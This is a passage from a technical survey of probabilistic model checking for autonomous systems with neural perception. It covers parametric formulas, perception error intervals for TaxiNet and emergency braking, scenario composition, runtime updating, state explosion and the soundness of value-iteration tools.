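Parametric model checking leaves the unknown probabilities as symbols and returns the failure probability as a formula. The earlier expression 0.01 + 0.02d for action B is a simple example. Loops in the model produce fractions. For the mobile robot that waits whenever its network predicts a collision, let m be the probability of missing a collision course and f the probability of a false alarm. Solving the robot's equation gives a collision probability of

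0.2m / (0.8 + 0.2m − 0.6f).

Once the formula exists, an analyst can try new values without running the model checker again. Its derivatives also show how strongly the answer depends on each estimate. For TaxiNet, the probability of failing through two wrong right turns is

w × [c·q + l·(q + s)],

where w = 0.266 is the probability of the first wrong turn. For an aircraft right of centre, c and l are the probabilities that the network places it in the centre or left of centre. For one that points right, q and s are the probabilities that the network estimates its heading as left or straight.

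Multiplying the derivative for each estimate by the distance from the estimate to its upper 95% limit shows how much that estimate's uncertainty could add to the failure probability. This product is a better guide to where to collect more data than the derivative alone, because some estimates are already precise.

| Error in the second step | Estimate | Derivative | Distance to upper limit | Possible increase |
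|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right heading estimated as left (q) | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.0145 | 0.0013 |
| Right of centre estimated as centre (c) | 0.339 | 0.028 | 0.0164 | 0.0005 |
| Right of centre estimated as left of centre (l) | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.0019 | 0.0002 |

The last error has the largest derivative but contributes the least uncertainty. The best images to collect are those of an aircraft pointing right. Halving the interval for q would take about four times as many of these images, or roughly 5,900 more. Only 18% of the existing test images show this heading, so collecting only these would require far fewer new images than quadrupling the whole test set.

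Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, automated this reasoning. In their main example, they estimate how long a delivery vehicle that sometimes slips takes to travel through an area with five types of terrain. The slipping probability with the largest derivative was estimated from 60 samples, and another with a smaller derivative from only 12. One more sample from the second terrain lowered the upper bound on the journey time by about 2.7 steps, compared with 0.07 for one more from the first. A third terrain had a derivative of zero because the vehicle's route never crossed it. In larger tests, choosing samples this way brought the bound close to the true value faster than sampling evenly or always sampling the widest interval.

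*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) presents VERACITY, a tool that divides a testing budget among the parts of a system. It gives more tests to parts that strongly affect an undecided requirement and fewer to parts that are expensive to test. After each round it recomputes the intervals, and it stops when every requirement is clearly met or one is clearly violated. For a remote patient-monitoring service, VERACITY confirmed three requirements at a testing cost of 55,000 units, compared with 125,000 when the budget was divided evenly. The test results came from a random number generator with known probabilities, so the experiment measured only how well VERACITY spent the budget.

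### FACT and its successors

VERACITY builds on FACT, a model checker that computes confidence intervals. FACT calculates an interval for each unknown probability, obtains the formula for the property, and then searches for the formula's lowest and highest values within those intervals. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applied FACT to TaxiNet and found that it could handle only very short runs.

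With a two-hour limit, FACT could not get beyond N = 4, which allows three control steps. This is the first horizon at which the aircraft can leave the taxiway. By contrast, PRISM computed a point estimate for N = 30 in less than a tenth of a second.

Even reaching N = 4 required leaving out every transition that never occurred in the test data, although the researchers acknowledged that each one should have had its own parameter. For heading failures at N = 3, FACT took 5.8 seconds without these transitions and 140.7 seconds with them. The intervals were almost the same, which fits the small change from 0.0098 to 0.0099 in the two-step calculation. This doesn't show that leaving the transitions out is safe for longer runs or other properties, and FACT produced no results with them included that could test this. The researchers also suggested analysing the network to prove that it can't make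 these errors.

FACT also had trouble with very small probabilities. The chance that TaxiNet's run-time guard aborts the run is about one in a million, and the intervals FACT computed for this probability did not consistently widen as the confidence level rose. The researchers suspected numerical problems in the optimisation software. The problem is worrying for safety work, where probabilities this small are common.

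The formula is the main bottleneck. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* that the formula can involve polynomials of very high degree. For an MDP, the best policy may also change with the parameters, so each region of parameter values can need its own formula.

*Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (2021) describes one successor, fPMC, which splits the model into fragments and uses Storm to find a formula for each. The TaxiNet researchers found fPMC too immature for their models. *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (2022) reports that fPMC's formulas agreed with PRISM and Storm at randomly chosen parameter values, but that comparison tested correctness and did not include TaxiNet.

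Chi and colleagues approximate the formula with a simple polynomial instead of computing it exactly. Their tool, PacPMA, runs an ordinary model checker at many randomly chosen parameter values and fits the polynomial to the results. It guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the polynomial is accurate to within a stated margin for all but a small fraction of parameter values. Chi and colleagues tested its search for the highest and lowest values on 2,997 benchmark problems. The guarantee's exception is a drawback for safety, because the most dangerous parameter values could lie in the fraction it doesn't cover. They note that a bound for every value would need a further verification step.

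An analyst who needs only an upper bound can avoid the formula by using an interval MDP, although this treats shared quantities as separate. PRISM can now analyse interval MDPs directly. The feasible model size depends on the method. Badings and colleagues computed an ordinary result for a chain with 1.28 million states and 1,000 parameters in about 15 minutes. When they replaced the probabilities with intervals and used linear programming, a chain with 80,000 states took longer than their one-hour limit.

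### Variation inside a bin

A confidence interval for a bin describes the average error rate across it, but the system is always at one particular point. Cleaveland and colleagues tackle this problem for a car that brakes automatically when a network detects an obstacle ahead. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the possible distances to the obstacle into bins.
2. In each bin, count how often the network detects the obstacle and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, using the union bound to set the confidence level.
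3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection probability inside the bin.

The third step matters because more data doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, an artificial detector finds the obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. Readings spread evenly between these distances average 0.5. As the number of readings grows, the interval narrows around 0.5, but a car that has just come within 40 metres of the obstacle still detects it with a probability of only 0.38.

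To estimate the variation, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve, to all the readings. They take the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in the bin, subtract it from the lower end of the interval and add it to the upper end. In the example, the difference is about 0.245, so with plenty of data the final interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.75.

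Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer readings. Suppose there are 10,000 readings, spread evenly over 100 metres. For a bin centred at 35 metres, where the artificial detector succeeds half the time, the interval extends this far on either side of 0.5:

| Bin width | Readings in the bin | Margin for limited data | Margin for variation in the bin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.29 |
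| 2 m | 200 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 m | 50 | 0.250 | 0.012 | 0.26 |

The first margin grows quickly as the bins get narrower, because each bin has fewer readings and the union bound has to cover more bins. A method that uses only point estimates has no such trade-off, and its model appears to improve with every extra bin.

### The emergency braking test

Cleaveland and colleagues then tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with YOLO11, a standard object-detection network. They drove towards a parked car 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 readings. From these they built several models and used PRISM to compute the probability of stopping safely from 50 metres at 20 metres per second. To check the answers, they ran the braking system 500 times from the same distance and speed. The car crashed in 330 runs, so the probability of stopping safely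 was about 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.38.

Every model gave a range of safety probabilities because dividing the car's motion into discrete states already introduces some uncertainty. The table shows whether each range agreed with the simulated runs.

| Perception model | Agreement with the simulated runs |
|---|---|
| Point estimates | For no bin width |
| Confidence intervals without widening | Only for narrow bins |
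| Confidence intervals of the fitted curve itself | Not for narrow bins |
| Confidence intervals with widening | For every bin width |

This is good evidence against using point estimates, since that model's range missed the observed probability however finely the researchers divided the distance. It is weaker evidence that the full method is always conservative, because the method's proof assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each bin as the real detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues found that this assumption largely held in their experiments and left the theory for future work.

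The assumption could fail if the network had a narrow blind spot. Suppose the detection probability is 0.9 throughout a five-metre bin except for one half-metre stretch, where it drops to 0.1. The average is 0.82, and a smooth curve fitted to the whole range of distances would barely show the dip. The widened interval might go down to 0.75, far above the true minimum of 0.1. The stated 95% confidence doesn't include the risk of this kind of error. The fitted curve's own intervals failed in CARLA, which also suggests that the network's real detection probabilities don't follow a logistic curve exactly, though the curve was still good enough in that test to estimate the variation.

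The intervals also assume that the readings are independent, but consecutive images of the same parked car look very similar. Each run produced about 360 readings on average, or eight or nine per five-metre bin. If all the readings from one run in a bin gave the same result, the bin would contain about 500 independent observations instead of 4,300, and its confidence interval should be roughly three times as wide.

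A very cautious bound can lead engineers to reject a system that is safe enough. Agreement with the simulated runs doesn't show that a bound is useful, since a range from 0 to 1 would have agreed too. The full method's ranges were quite broad when the bins were wide. With the artificial detector, 70% of the widening was still enough to include the true safety probability, but the researchers could establish this only because they knew that probability. In CARLA, 500 runs were easily enough to check a system that crashed two times in three. By the 3/p rule, confirming a bound of one crash in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 runs without a crash.

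## Allowing for changing conditions and repeated errors

A confidence interval allows for chance in the selection of test images. It also assumes that the system will operate in the conditions the test data represent, and that errors at successive steps are independent, given the model's current state. Collecting more images does not make either assumption more accurate. If either is false, a narrow interval can still be far from the true failure probability.

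### Three misses in a row

Suppose a warning system fails when its network misses a sign in three successive camera frames. In 90% of scenes the view is clear, and the network misses the sign in 1% of frames. In the other 10%, low sun shines into the lens, and it misses the sign in 50% of frames. These numbers are invented. The average miss rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.059, or 5.9%.

If the model draws each frame's error independently at this rate, the failure probability is 0.059³, or about 0.0002. But the sun hardly moves between frames. If every scene stays the same for all three, the failure probability is

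0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.50³ ≈ 0.0125,

which is about 61 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the scenes with glare. Even a million independent test frames would not reveal the problem. They would narrow the average miss rate to within about 0.05 percentage points, and the upper bound on three misses would be 0.00021, still almost 60 times too low.

Adding the scene type to the state fixes this. The Markov chain first moves to "clear" with probability 0.9 or to "glare" with probability 0.1, and the probability of a miss then depends on the scene type. If scenes can change between frames, the chain also needs transitions for those changes. The table gives the failure probability when a fresh scene may replace the old one before each new frame.

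| Chance of a fresh scene before each new frame | Probability of three misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.0104 |
| 0.5 | 0.0039 |
| 1 | 0.0002 |

Treating frames as independent is correct only in the last row.

To build this chain, an engineer has to label the test images by scene type and estimate how often each type occurs. If nobody knows how common glare is, the engineer can model the scene type as a nondeterministic choice, and the maximum failure probability is then 0.125.

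The scene types also have to be fine enough that misses within each type are independent. If the sign is completely invisible in half of the glare scenes and the network always finds it in the other half, the miss rate in glare is still 50%, but the probability of three misses rises from 0.0125 to about 0.05. Recorded sequences can reveal this problem. If misses in glare were independent, three in a row would occur in one glare scene in eight, so a much higher proportion means that the state still lacks something important.

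### TaxiNet in bright and dark images

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues accounted for lighting in TaxiNet by dividing the test images into a bright set and a dark set and building a separate perception abstraction from each. The network puts the heading in the correct bin for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so the overall accuracy of 70% is too low for bright conditions and too high for dark ones.

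The kind of error also differs between bright and dark images. For a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead, the network was right on 964 bright images and placed the heading too far left on 44. In the dark, it was right on 499 and placed the heading too far left on 621. This leftward bias caused nearly all the heading failures in the earlier two-step calculation, and it appears to come mostly from the dark images.

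Watson and colleagues define a scenario as a fixed number of steps in one condition, here 20 steps in bright or dark light. The table gives the worst-case probability, over two scenarios, that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or exceeds its heading limit. The aircraft has a probability of at least 0.9 of being centred and straight in the near-nominal start, and of being on the far right in the other of the two starts.

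| Lighting | Near-nominal start | Far-right start |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The pooled model in effect picks the lighting at random again at every step. For a near-nominal start, its failure probability is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and little more than half the correct value for a dark one. It is a reasonable average across the two conditions. The three accuracies imply that about 43% of the images are bright, and if 43% of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, at most about 33% would fail. But an operator planning night flights needs the probability for a dark taxiway, which is 0.551.

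The researchers advise against taking the absolute numbers literally, because the model of the aircraft is very simple. Within each scenario, the model still assumes that the network's estimates depend only on the lighting and the aircraft's current bins. A smear on the lens that lasts for all 20 steps would violate this assumption, and neither scenario covers dusk.

### Combining scenarios

A summary of each scenario makes it possible to analyse long sequences without building a new model for each one. For a starting state s, let b(s) be the probability of failing during the scenario, and let A(s, s′) be the probability of finishing it in state s′ without a failure. Now suppose a second scenario follows the first. The system can fail during the first, or it can survive, arrive in some state s′ and fail from there. The total failure probability is therefore

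b(s) = b₁(s) + Σ A₁(s, s′) · b₂(s′), summed over all s′.

A system that survives both scenarios must be in some state s′ between them, so the matrix for the pair is the product A₁A₂. The summary of the pair is (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂). This is the same size as the summary of a single scenario, so further scenarios can be added in the same way.

The paper illustrates its method with a scenario that has two working states.

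| Start | Fails | Finishes in state 1 | Finishes in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If this scenario occurs twice, a system that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

This calculation is exact, but it requires a known sequence. For unknown sequences, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that needs a set of starting distributions with two properties. From any distribution in the set, no scenario may have a failure probability above e. And if the system survives a scenario, its new distribution over the states must also belong to the set. The probability of surviving the next scenario is then always at least 1 − e, whatever came before. The probability of surviving k scenarios is at least (1 − e)^k, so the probability of failure is at most

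1 − (1 − e)^k.

If e is 0.05, the bound for ten scenarios is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

The rule is sound for any order of scenarios and does not assume independence, because each factor bounds the probability of surviving a scenario given that the system has survived so far. It is loose because it applies the failure rate of the worst scenario from the worst start to every scenario, and a real run rarely meets both every time. In the two-state example, the paper gives e as 0.15 for starts with a probability of at most 0.7 for either state, but a start with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 fails with probability 0.17. With e corrected to 0.17, the bound for ten repetitions is 0.84, while the exact worst case is 0.80.

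The gap can be much wider when the conditions differ. For TaxiNet with any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the researchers use an e of 0.306, and the bound after five is 0.84. For bright scenarios alone, they can use an e of 0.01 with a suitable start, and the bound after five is 0.05.

They also simulated a small racing car, with separate scenarios for straights, left turns and right turns. The value of e was 0.74 for arbitrary tracks but 0.13 for tracks without left turns. A designer could therefore improve the guarantee by keeping the car off tracks with left turns until it steers through those turns better.

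### Updating probabilities during operation

Scenarios cover only anticipated changes. For other changes, a system can record its errors as it runs and recompute the failure probability. Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2011), in *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, pointed out that ordinary model checkers are unsuitable for recomputing the probability this way without modification. A common solution, explained in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), is to use parametric model checking to derive a formula for the failure probability before a mission, when time and power are plentiful.

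Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, give the standard way to update an error probability. Suppose the earlier estimate is p₀, the engineers trust it as much as n₀ observations, and k errors occur in n new observations. The new estimate is

p = n₀/(n₀ + n) · p₀ + n/(n₀ + n) · k/n.

Large values of n₀ make the estimate stable but slow to change. For example, the mobile robot in the DeepDECS study has a network that misses 9.5% of collision courses. With the robot's simple waiting controller, this gives a collision probability of 0.028, below the limit of 0.1. If the miss rate suddenly rises to 40% and the earlier estimate has a weight of 1,000 observations, then 200 more collision courses with 80 misses raise the estimated miss rate to only 14.6%. The formula then gives a collision probability of 0.042, although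 the true value is 0.107, which exceeds the limit. The robot would need about 9,100 new observations before the computed probability passed the limit.

One remedy is to give old observations less weight. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) does this for a robot that helps people dress, because a user's behaviour can change during the task. An observation's weight falls by a factor α with each unit of time. But if the weights fall quickly enough to reveal a change, too little information remains to confirm that errors are very rare. For example, if α is 1.01 and there is one observation per unit, an observation loses half its weight after about 70 more, and the estimate never contains more information than about 200 equally weighted observations would. By the 3/p rule, even a perfect recent record would then support only an error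 rate below 1.5%.

All of these updates also require the robot to find out when its network was wrong. A robot that overlooks an approaching vehicle has no record of the error unless another sensor detects the vehicle or the two collide.

### Detecting a sudden change

A system can look for the moment when the error rate changed, instead of continuously discarding old data. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that begins with a range of plausible values for a probability. As long as the observed frequency stays inside the range, the estimated interval narrows. If the frequency leaves the range, the interval starts to widen, which triggers a search for the most likely time of the change. The method then makes a new estimate using data from after the change.

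The researchers tested it on artificial records with an initial probability of 0.3 and a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.4.

| True change | Alarm at observation | Estimated time of change |
|---|---|---|
| To 0.7 at observation 500 | 690 | 504 |
| To 0.5 at observation 500 | 976 | 492 |
| To 0.4 at observation 500 | None | – |
| To 0.7 at observation 500, back to 0.3 at 600 | None | – |
| Gradually to 0.7 between 500 and 900 | 1,003 | 651 |

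The delays occur because the overall frequency still includes the observations from before the change. The first 500 observations contain about 150 events. If the probability then becomes 0.7, the overall frequency after j more observations is (150 + 0.7j)/(500 + j), which passes 0.4 when j is about 167. A rise to 0.4 can never push the overall frequency clearly above 0.4, and the brief change raises it only to 0.37.

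With more sensitive settings, the method detected both missed changes. It detected the small change at observation 924 when using only the latest 500 observations, and the start of the brief change when using a narrower plausible range. But with both settings together, it raised four false alarms on a record with no changes. Each analysis took less than a second.

The probabilities in these tests were large. If a network's miss rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the next 1,000 observations would contain only one miss on average, and that miss might cause an accident. *PRESTO* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) notes that adaptive systems typically respond only after violating a requirement, and uses parametric model checking to predict such violations instead.

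When a failure is so serious that engineers hope never to observe one, the estimate of its rate depends heavily on the initial guess. Suppose the guess is one catastrophic failure in 10,000 hours, and 1,000 hours pass without one. If the guess has the weight of 100 hours of data, the standard update reduces the rate to about 0.9 in 100,000 hours. If it has the weight of 10,000 hours, the updated rate is about 9.1 in 100,000 hours, ten times higher.

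*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires less prior knowledge and computes a range of estimates that covers every complete prior consistent with it. For example, engineers might say only that they are 90% sure the failure rate is below one in 10,000 hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the estimated rate could range from practically zero to 1.4 in 10,000 hours. The study applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that inspects and repairs offshore wind turbines.

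### Testing a model in a new environment

Before moving a system to a new environment, engineers can check whether the old model still applies. Peper and colleagues start from an interval MDP and collect data from the new environment. For each state, they compute the probability, given the new data, that the true error probabilities lie inside the old intervals, and then take the median over all states.

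In a simulated task in which an agent steers towards a waypoint, this median was between 0.65 and 0.78 when the environment had not changed. It was 0.0000 in all ten environments with a constant bias in the estimated position. The median separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large. Even the mildest reduced the agent's success rate from 100% to about 51%. The researchers left out smaller shifts, where an engineer most needs help, because they couldn't classify them conclusively. The median can also look normal when the intervals are wrong in almost half of the states, including the ones that matter most for safety.

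Conformal prediction is an alternative that doesn't need a detailed table of errors, but it has the same problem. If 99 test runs give 99 position errors, the next error has about a 1% chance of exceeding the largest of them. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that this reasoning requires exchangeable data, which means that the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability. If the test runs took place in summer and the next one takes place in snow, the data aren't exchangeable and the 1% no longer holds.

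### What perception must satisfy

The stricter run-time guard in the follow-up TaxiNet study by Păsăreanu and colleagues does not depend on any error rates. The method behind it derives the conditions that perception has to satisfy for the aircraft to stay safe:

1. Model the controller and the aircraft, and allow the network to produce any estimate at any step.
2. Mark the failure states and work backwards to find the estimates that lead to them.
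3. Describe the runs by their estimates alone, because the aircraft cannot observe its true position. If the same sequence of estimates could lead to failure in one run and not in another, treat it as unsafe.
4. Keep the remaining sequences as the assumption that perception must satisfy.

With three position bins, the resulting assumption has only seven states. With 101 bins it has 301, and computing it takes 82 seconds.

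If step 3 keeps the true positions as well, the method also gives requirements for single images. For example, an aircraft that is right of centre and pointing right has to turn left immediately. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do this: right of centre and pointing right, right of centre and pointing straight, or centred and pointing right. The last two are wrong but harmless. The study's industrial partner uses such requirements to help specify what the network should do, which is normally hard to write down.

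These results hold in snow, in darkness and for any camera, provided that the model of the controller and aircraft is correct, but they don't include probabilities. To estimate how often a network breaks the assumption, or how often the guard would stop the aircraft, engineers have to run the network on test images, and the estimates again depend on the conditions in those images. In unfamiliar weather, the guard might stop the aircraft every few metres. If stopping is itself dangerous, the failure probability also remains unknown.

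### Missing conditions and deliberate attacks

If a condition never occurred in the data, the frequencies show only that it was probably rare where the data came from. Suppose a team records 15,000 independent approaches to a No Entry sign, none of them in snow. By the 3/p rule, snow could still affect up to one approach in 5,000. The team has no images of snow, so the only safe assumption is that the network misses every sign in it. Snow alone could then add 0.0002 to the failure probability, which is the entire allowance in Pai's warning system. If the team recorded only in summer, it could not claim that snow is rare, and would have to collect winter data or forbid the system's use in snow.

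Deliberate attacks are even harder to allow for, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the network fails. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 test images, but this is weak evidence about whether someone could paint marks on the taxiway that cause that mistake. Random sampling might never find such marks, even if they work every time.

A model checker can still compute the worst case for an attacker with stated powers, by treating the attacker's decisions as choices in an MDP. In the two-step TaxiNet model, an attacker who controls every estimate can make the aircraft fail with certainty by causing two turns in the same direction. Now suppose the attacker can corrupt only one image. The best plan is to wait for the network to make a wrong turn by itself and then force another in the same direction. The failure probability is

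0.266 + 0.121 = 0.387,

about 40 times the value of 0.0098 without an attack. A change detector would be unlikely to help, because a single corrupted image barely affects the average.

An analyst would have to multiply 0.387 by the probability of an attack to get an overall failure probability. Years without an attack are poor evidence for estimating that probability, because it could rise suddenly if someone published a working method.

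## Making the computation feasible

Almost every improvement described so far makes the model larger. Recording whether a taxiway is bright or dark doubles the number of states, and halving the width of the bins for position and heading quadruples it. These factors multiply, so a model detailed enough to be accurate can be too large to check, a problem researchers call state explosion.

### How fast models grow

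Suppose a drone's state consists of six continuous variables, three for position and three for velocity. Dividing each into 100 parts gives 100⁶, or a trillion, cells. Storing one 8-byte number per cell, such as its failure probability, takes 8 terabytes. If each cell has ten transitions and each transition takes 16 bytes, the transitions need another 160 terabytes. At 168 bytes per cell, a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold just under 100 million cells.

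A seventh variable would multiply the number of cells in the drone's model by 100. Dividing each of the six variables into ten intervals instead of 100 would reduce the model to a million cells, but cells that wide can produce a useless upper bound of 1.0 on the failure probability, like the one Katz and colleagues first obtained for aircraft collision avoidance.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, note that the time to compute a reachability probability is polynomial in the number of states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. The safety requirement can add states too. RECREG, which overrides unsafe actions during reinforcement learning, tracks each safety rule with a small automaton, and its model has a state for every combination of environment state and automaton state. A rule whose automaton has ten states can make the model ten times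 larger.

### Size, network analysis and data

An analysis can be infeasible because the system model is too large, but also because analysing the network takes too much computation or there is too little data.

Proving what a network does over a whole region of inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Marzari and colleagues note that the worst-case time of exact methods grows exponentially with the network's size. Splitting the region into pieces helps when the network has few inputs. The collision avoidance networks have four, so halving every side of a region gives 16 pieces. A TaxiNet image contains 216,000 numbers, so the same split would give 2^216,000 pieces.

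For a controller with a few continuous inputs, the system model is usually the main limit. In the collision avoidance study, determining the networks' possible advisories took about 11 minutes of a ten-day computation. For a policy in a discrete model, the number of states is also the limit, because the program runs the network only once per state. The sepsis and taxi models that Gross checked this way had fewer than 17,000 states.

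Analysing a neural network that processes camera images takes so much computation that engineers replace the network with a perception abstraction. The amount of data then becomes the limit. For TaxiNet, PRISM analyses the small Markov chain almost instantly, but the limited number of test images leaves uncertainty in the result that a faster computer would not reduce.

### Storing a large model compactly

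A system with 40 sensors, each either working or failed, has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. A decision diagram represents such a model as a graph in which each node tests one variable and identical parts are stored only once. If the system fails only when all 40 sensors have failed, a diagram of the failure states needs just 40 nodes, one per sensor.

This technique made the early Bluetooth analysis possible. The models had more than 10 billion states, so storing one number per state in a plain list would have taken 80 gigabytes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that decision diagrams suit such protocols because their models are large but quite regular.

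Decision diagrams compress irregular models poorly. A perception abstraction has little effect on compression, because the same few probabilities recur throughout the model. But a neural policy that switches between actions in a scattered pattern can make the diagram as large as the list it replaces. Even when the transitions are regular, the results can be irregular, since every state may have a different failure probability. Andriushchenko and colleagues observe that model checkers now very often list all states and transitions explicitly.

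### Leaving out and merging states

COOL-MC saves space by building only the states that a given policy can reach from a given starting state, so the result applies only to that policy and starting state. Some tools also leave out states that the system rarely reaches. They compute a core, a set of states that the system leaves with probability at most ε. If the analyst counts every departure from the core as a failure, the computed failure probability is an upper bound that is at most ε too high. An ε of 10⁻⁶ is small enough for a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴ but too imprecise for one of 10⁻⁹.

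Merging equivalent states doesn't change the result. Two states are equivalent, or bisimilar, if they have the same labels and each can match the other's actions with the same probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent states. In the sensor example, only the number of failed sensors matters, so the trillion states merge into 41. However, the probabilities must be exactly equal. If engineers estimate a failure rate of 0.0101 for one sensor and 0.0099 for another, the states no longer match. To merge them, the engineers would have to pool the sensors' data, which they can justify only if the sensors really are alike.

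Finding equivalent states also takes time. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that merging them took longer than it saved on almost all of 80 benchmark problems, but a simpler reduction made many of the problems much faster to solve. This reduction removes states that are certain to lead to one particular other state within a limited number of steps.

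Merging can still be useful when combined with other methods. Andriushchenko and colleagues used Storm to generate a model of an attack on Bitcoin with 11,475 states and merge its states into 7,551, which took less than three seconds. A second model checker, mcsta, then computed the answer in 13 seconds, while Storm's own algorithm had not found one after two minutes. Because merging removed only a third of the states, most of the gain probably came from mcsta's algorithm.

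### Abstraction and composition

Abstraction groups states that are similar but not equivalent, so it gives bounds instead of an exact answer. The refinement method of Vinzent and colleagues is one example. Another method treats the abstract model as a game between two players. The first player makes the choices that exist in the original model, and the second decides which state in each group the system is in. Letting the second player help or hinder the first gives a lower and an upper bound. If the bounds are too far apart, the program splits some of the groups.

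Compositional methods analyse the parts of a system separately. Two parts with a million states each can have a trillion states when combined, so analysing them separately can reduce the total to two million. Analysing one part requires an assumption about the other, and the safe assumption is usually the worst case. The scenario summaries used for TaxiNet avoid this assumption when the order of scenarios is known, but the rule for unknown orders assumes the worst start to every scenario.

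### When value iteration stops too early

Even when a model fits in memory, the computed probability can be wrong. Suppose a machine repeats a task until it either causes a failure or ends safely, and each attempt has a one in 100 million chance of each outcome. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability of eventual failure is 0.5.

Ordinary value iteration starts at 0 for this state, and the first pass raises the value to 0.00000001. If the program stops when a pass changes the value by less than one in a million, it stops here and reports that value as the failure probability. If it stops only when the relative change is less than one in a million, it runs for about a million passes and reports 0.01, which is still 50 times too low. Because the iteration approaches the answer from below, stopping early always makes the system look safer than it is.

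Interval iteration avoids this by running a second calculation that starts at 1 for every state that can reach a failure and works down. After a million passes, the two values are about 0.01 and 0.99, so the program continues. It needs about 690 million passes to bring them within one in a million of each other. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents a method that is often faster because it also computes the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. In the example, it can divide the probability of having failed by the probability that the outcome has been decided, which gives 0.5 after the first pass. A third variant, optimistic value iteration, runs the ordinary method first, guesses an upper bound from the result, and checks the guess.

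In an MDP, if a policy can wait forever without failing, the upper bound on the waiting state's failure probability can stay at 1, because each update computes the new bound from the old one and returns the same value. Model checkers therefore find sets of states in which a policy can stay forever and merge each set into one state before they start the calculation.

Hartmanns and colleagues show that these problems also affect methods other than value iteration. One of their test models has only 41 states, but reaching the target takes a long run of lucky moves, and an unlucky one usually sends the system back to the start. The lowest and highest probabilities of reaching the target are 1/3 and 2/3, but ordinary value iteration gave 0.247 and 0.500 in both Storm and mcsta. If the target were a failure, the worst-case failure probability would be underestimated by a quarter. Policy iteration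 and linear programming are exact in theory, but their usual implementations round numbers and also gave wrong answers on slightly larger versions of the model. Only exact arithmetic with fractions always gave the right answer.

### Speed and accuracy of current tools

For the 80 benchmark problems, each method had 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A result counted as wrong if it differed from a known answer by more than 0.1%. The table shows the results for Storm.

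| Method | Solved, no error found | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming with the Gurobi solver | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Value iteration with exact fractions | 25 | 0 | 55 |

Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method overall, but the methods with guarantees solved more problems correctly. There is little reason to use ordinary value iteration in a safety analysis just because it is the tool's default. The benchmark favours all the methods to some extent, because Hartmanns and colleagues selected problems that at least one algorithm had solved in under two minutes.

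A method that is sound in theory can still be implemented incorrectly. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong results, interval iteration gave 12, and sound value iteration gave 13. The researchers attribute these results at least partly to errors in how mcsta merges the sets of states in which a policy can stay forever. Running a second tool would have exposed many of the wrong results.

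Another safeguard is a certificate, a table of values that an independent program can check. Suppose the table gives every failure state a value of 1 and every other state a value no lower than the weighted average of its successors' values for every available action. Then no entry is below the true maximum failure probability. Checking the table takes only one pass, although finding it may take millions. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) develops such certificates, and *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses the remaining rounding errors.

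Differences in what tools support matter more than small differences in speed. Shuffling the order of the states in memory was enough to make Storm's value iteration two to eight times slower. Hensel and colleagues report that Storm supported 96 of the 100 problems in a 2019 competition, while PRISM supported 58. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) describe 19 tools in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*. They find that support for basic questions about Markov chains is mature, but support for models in which the controller cannot observe the true state is still at an early stage.

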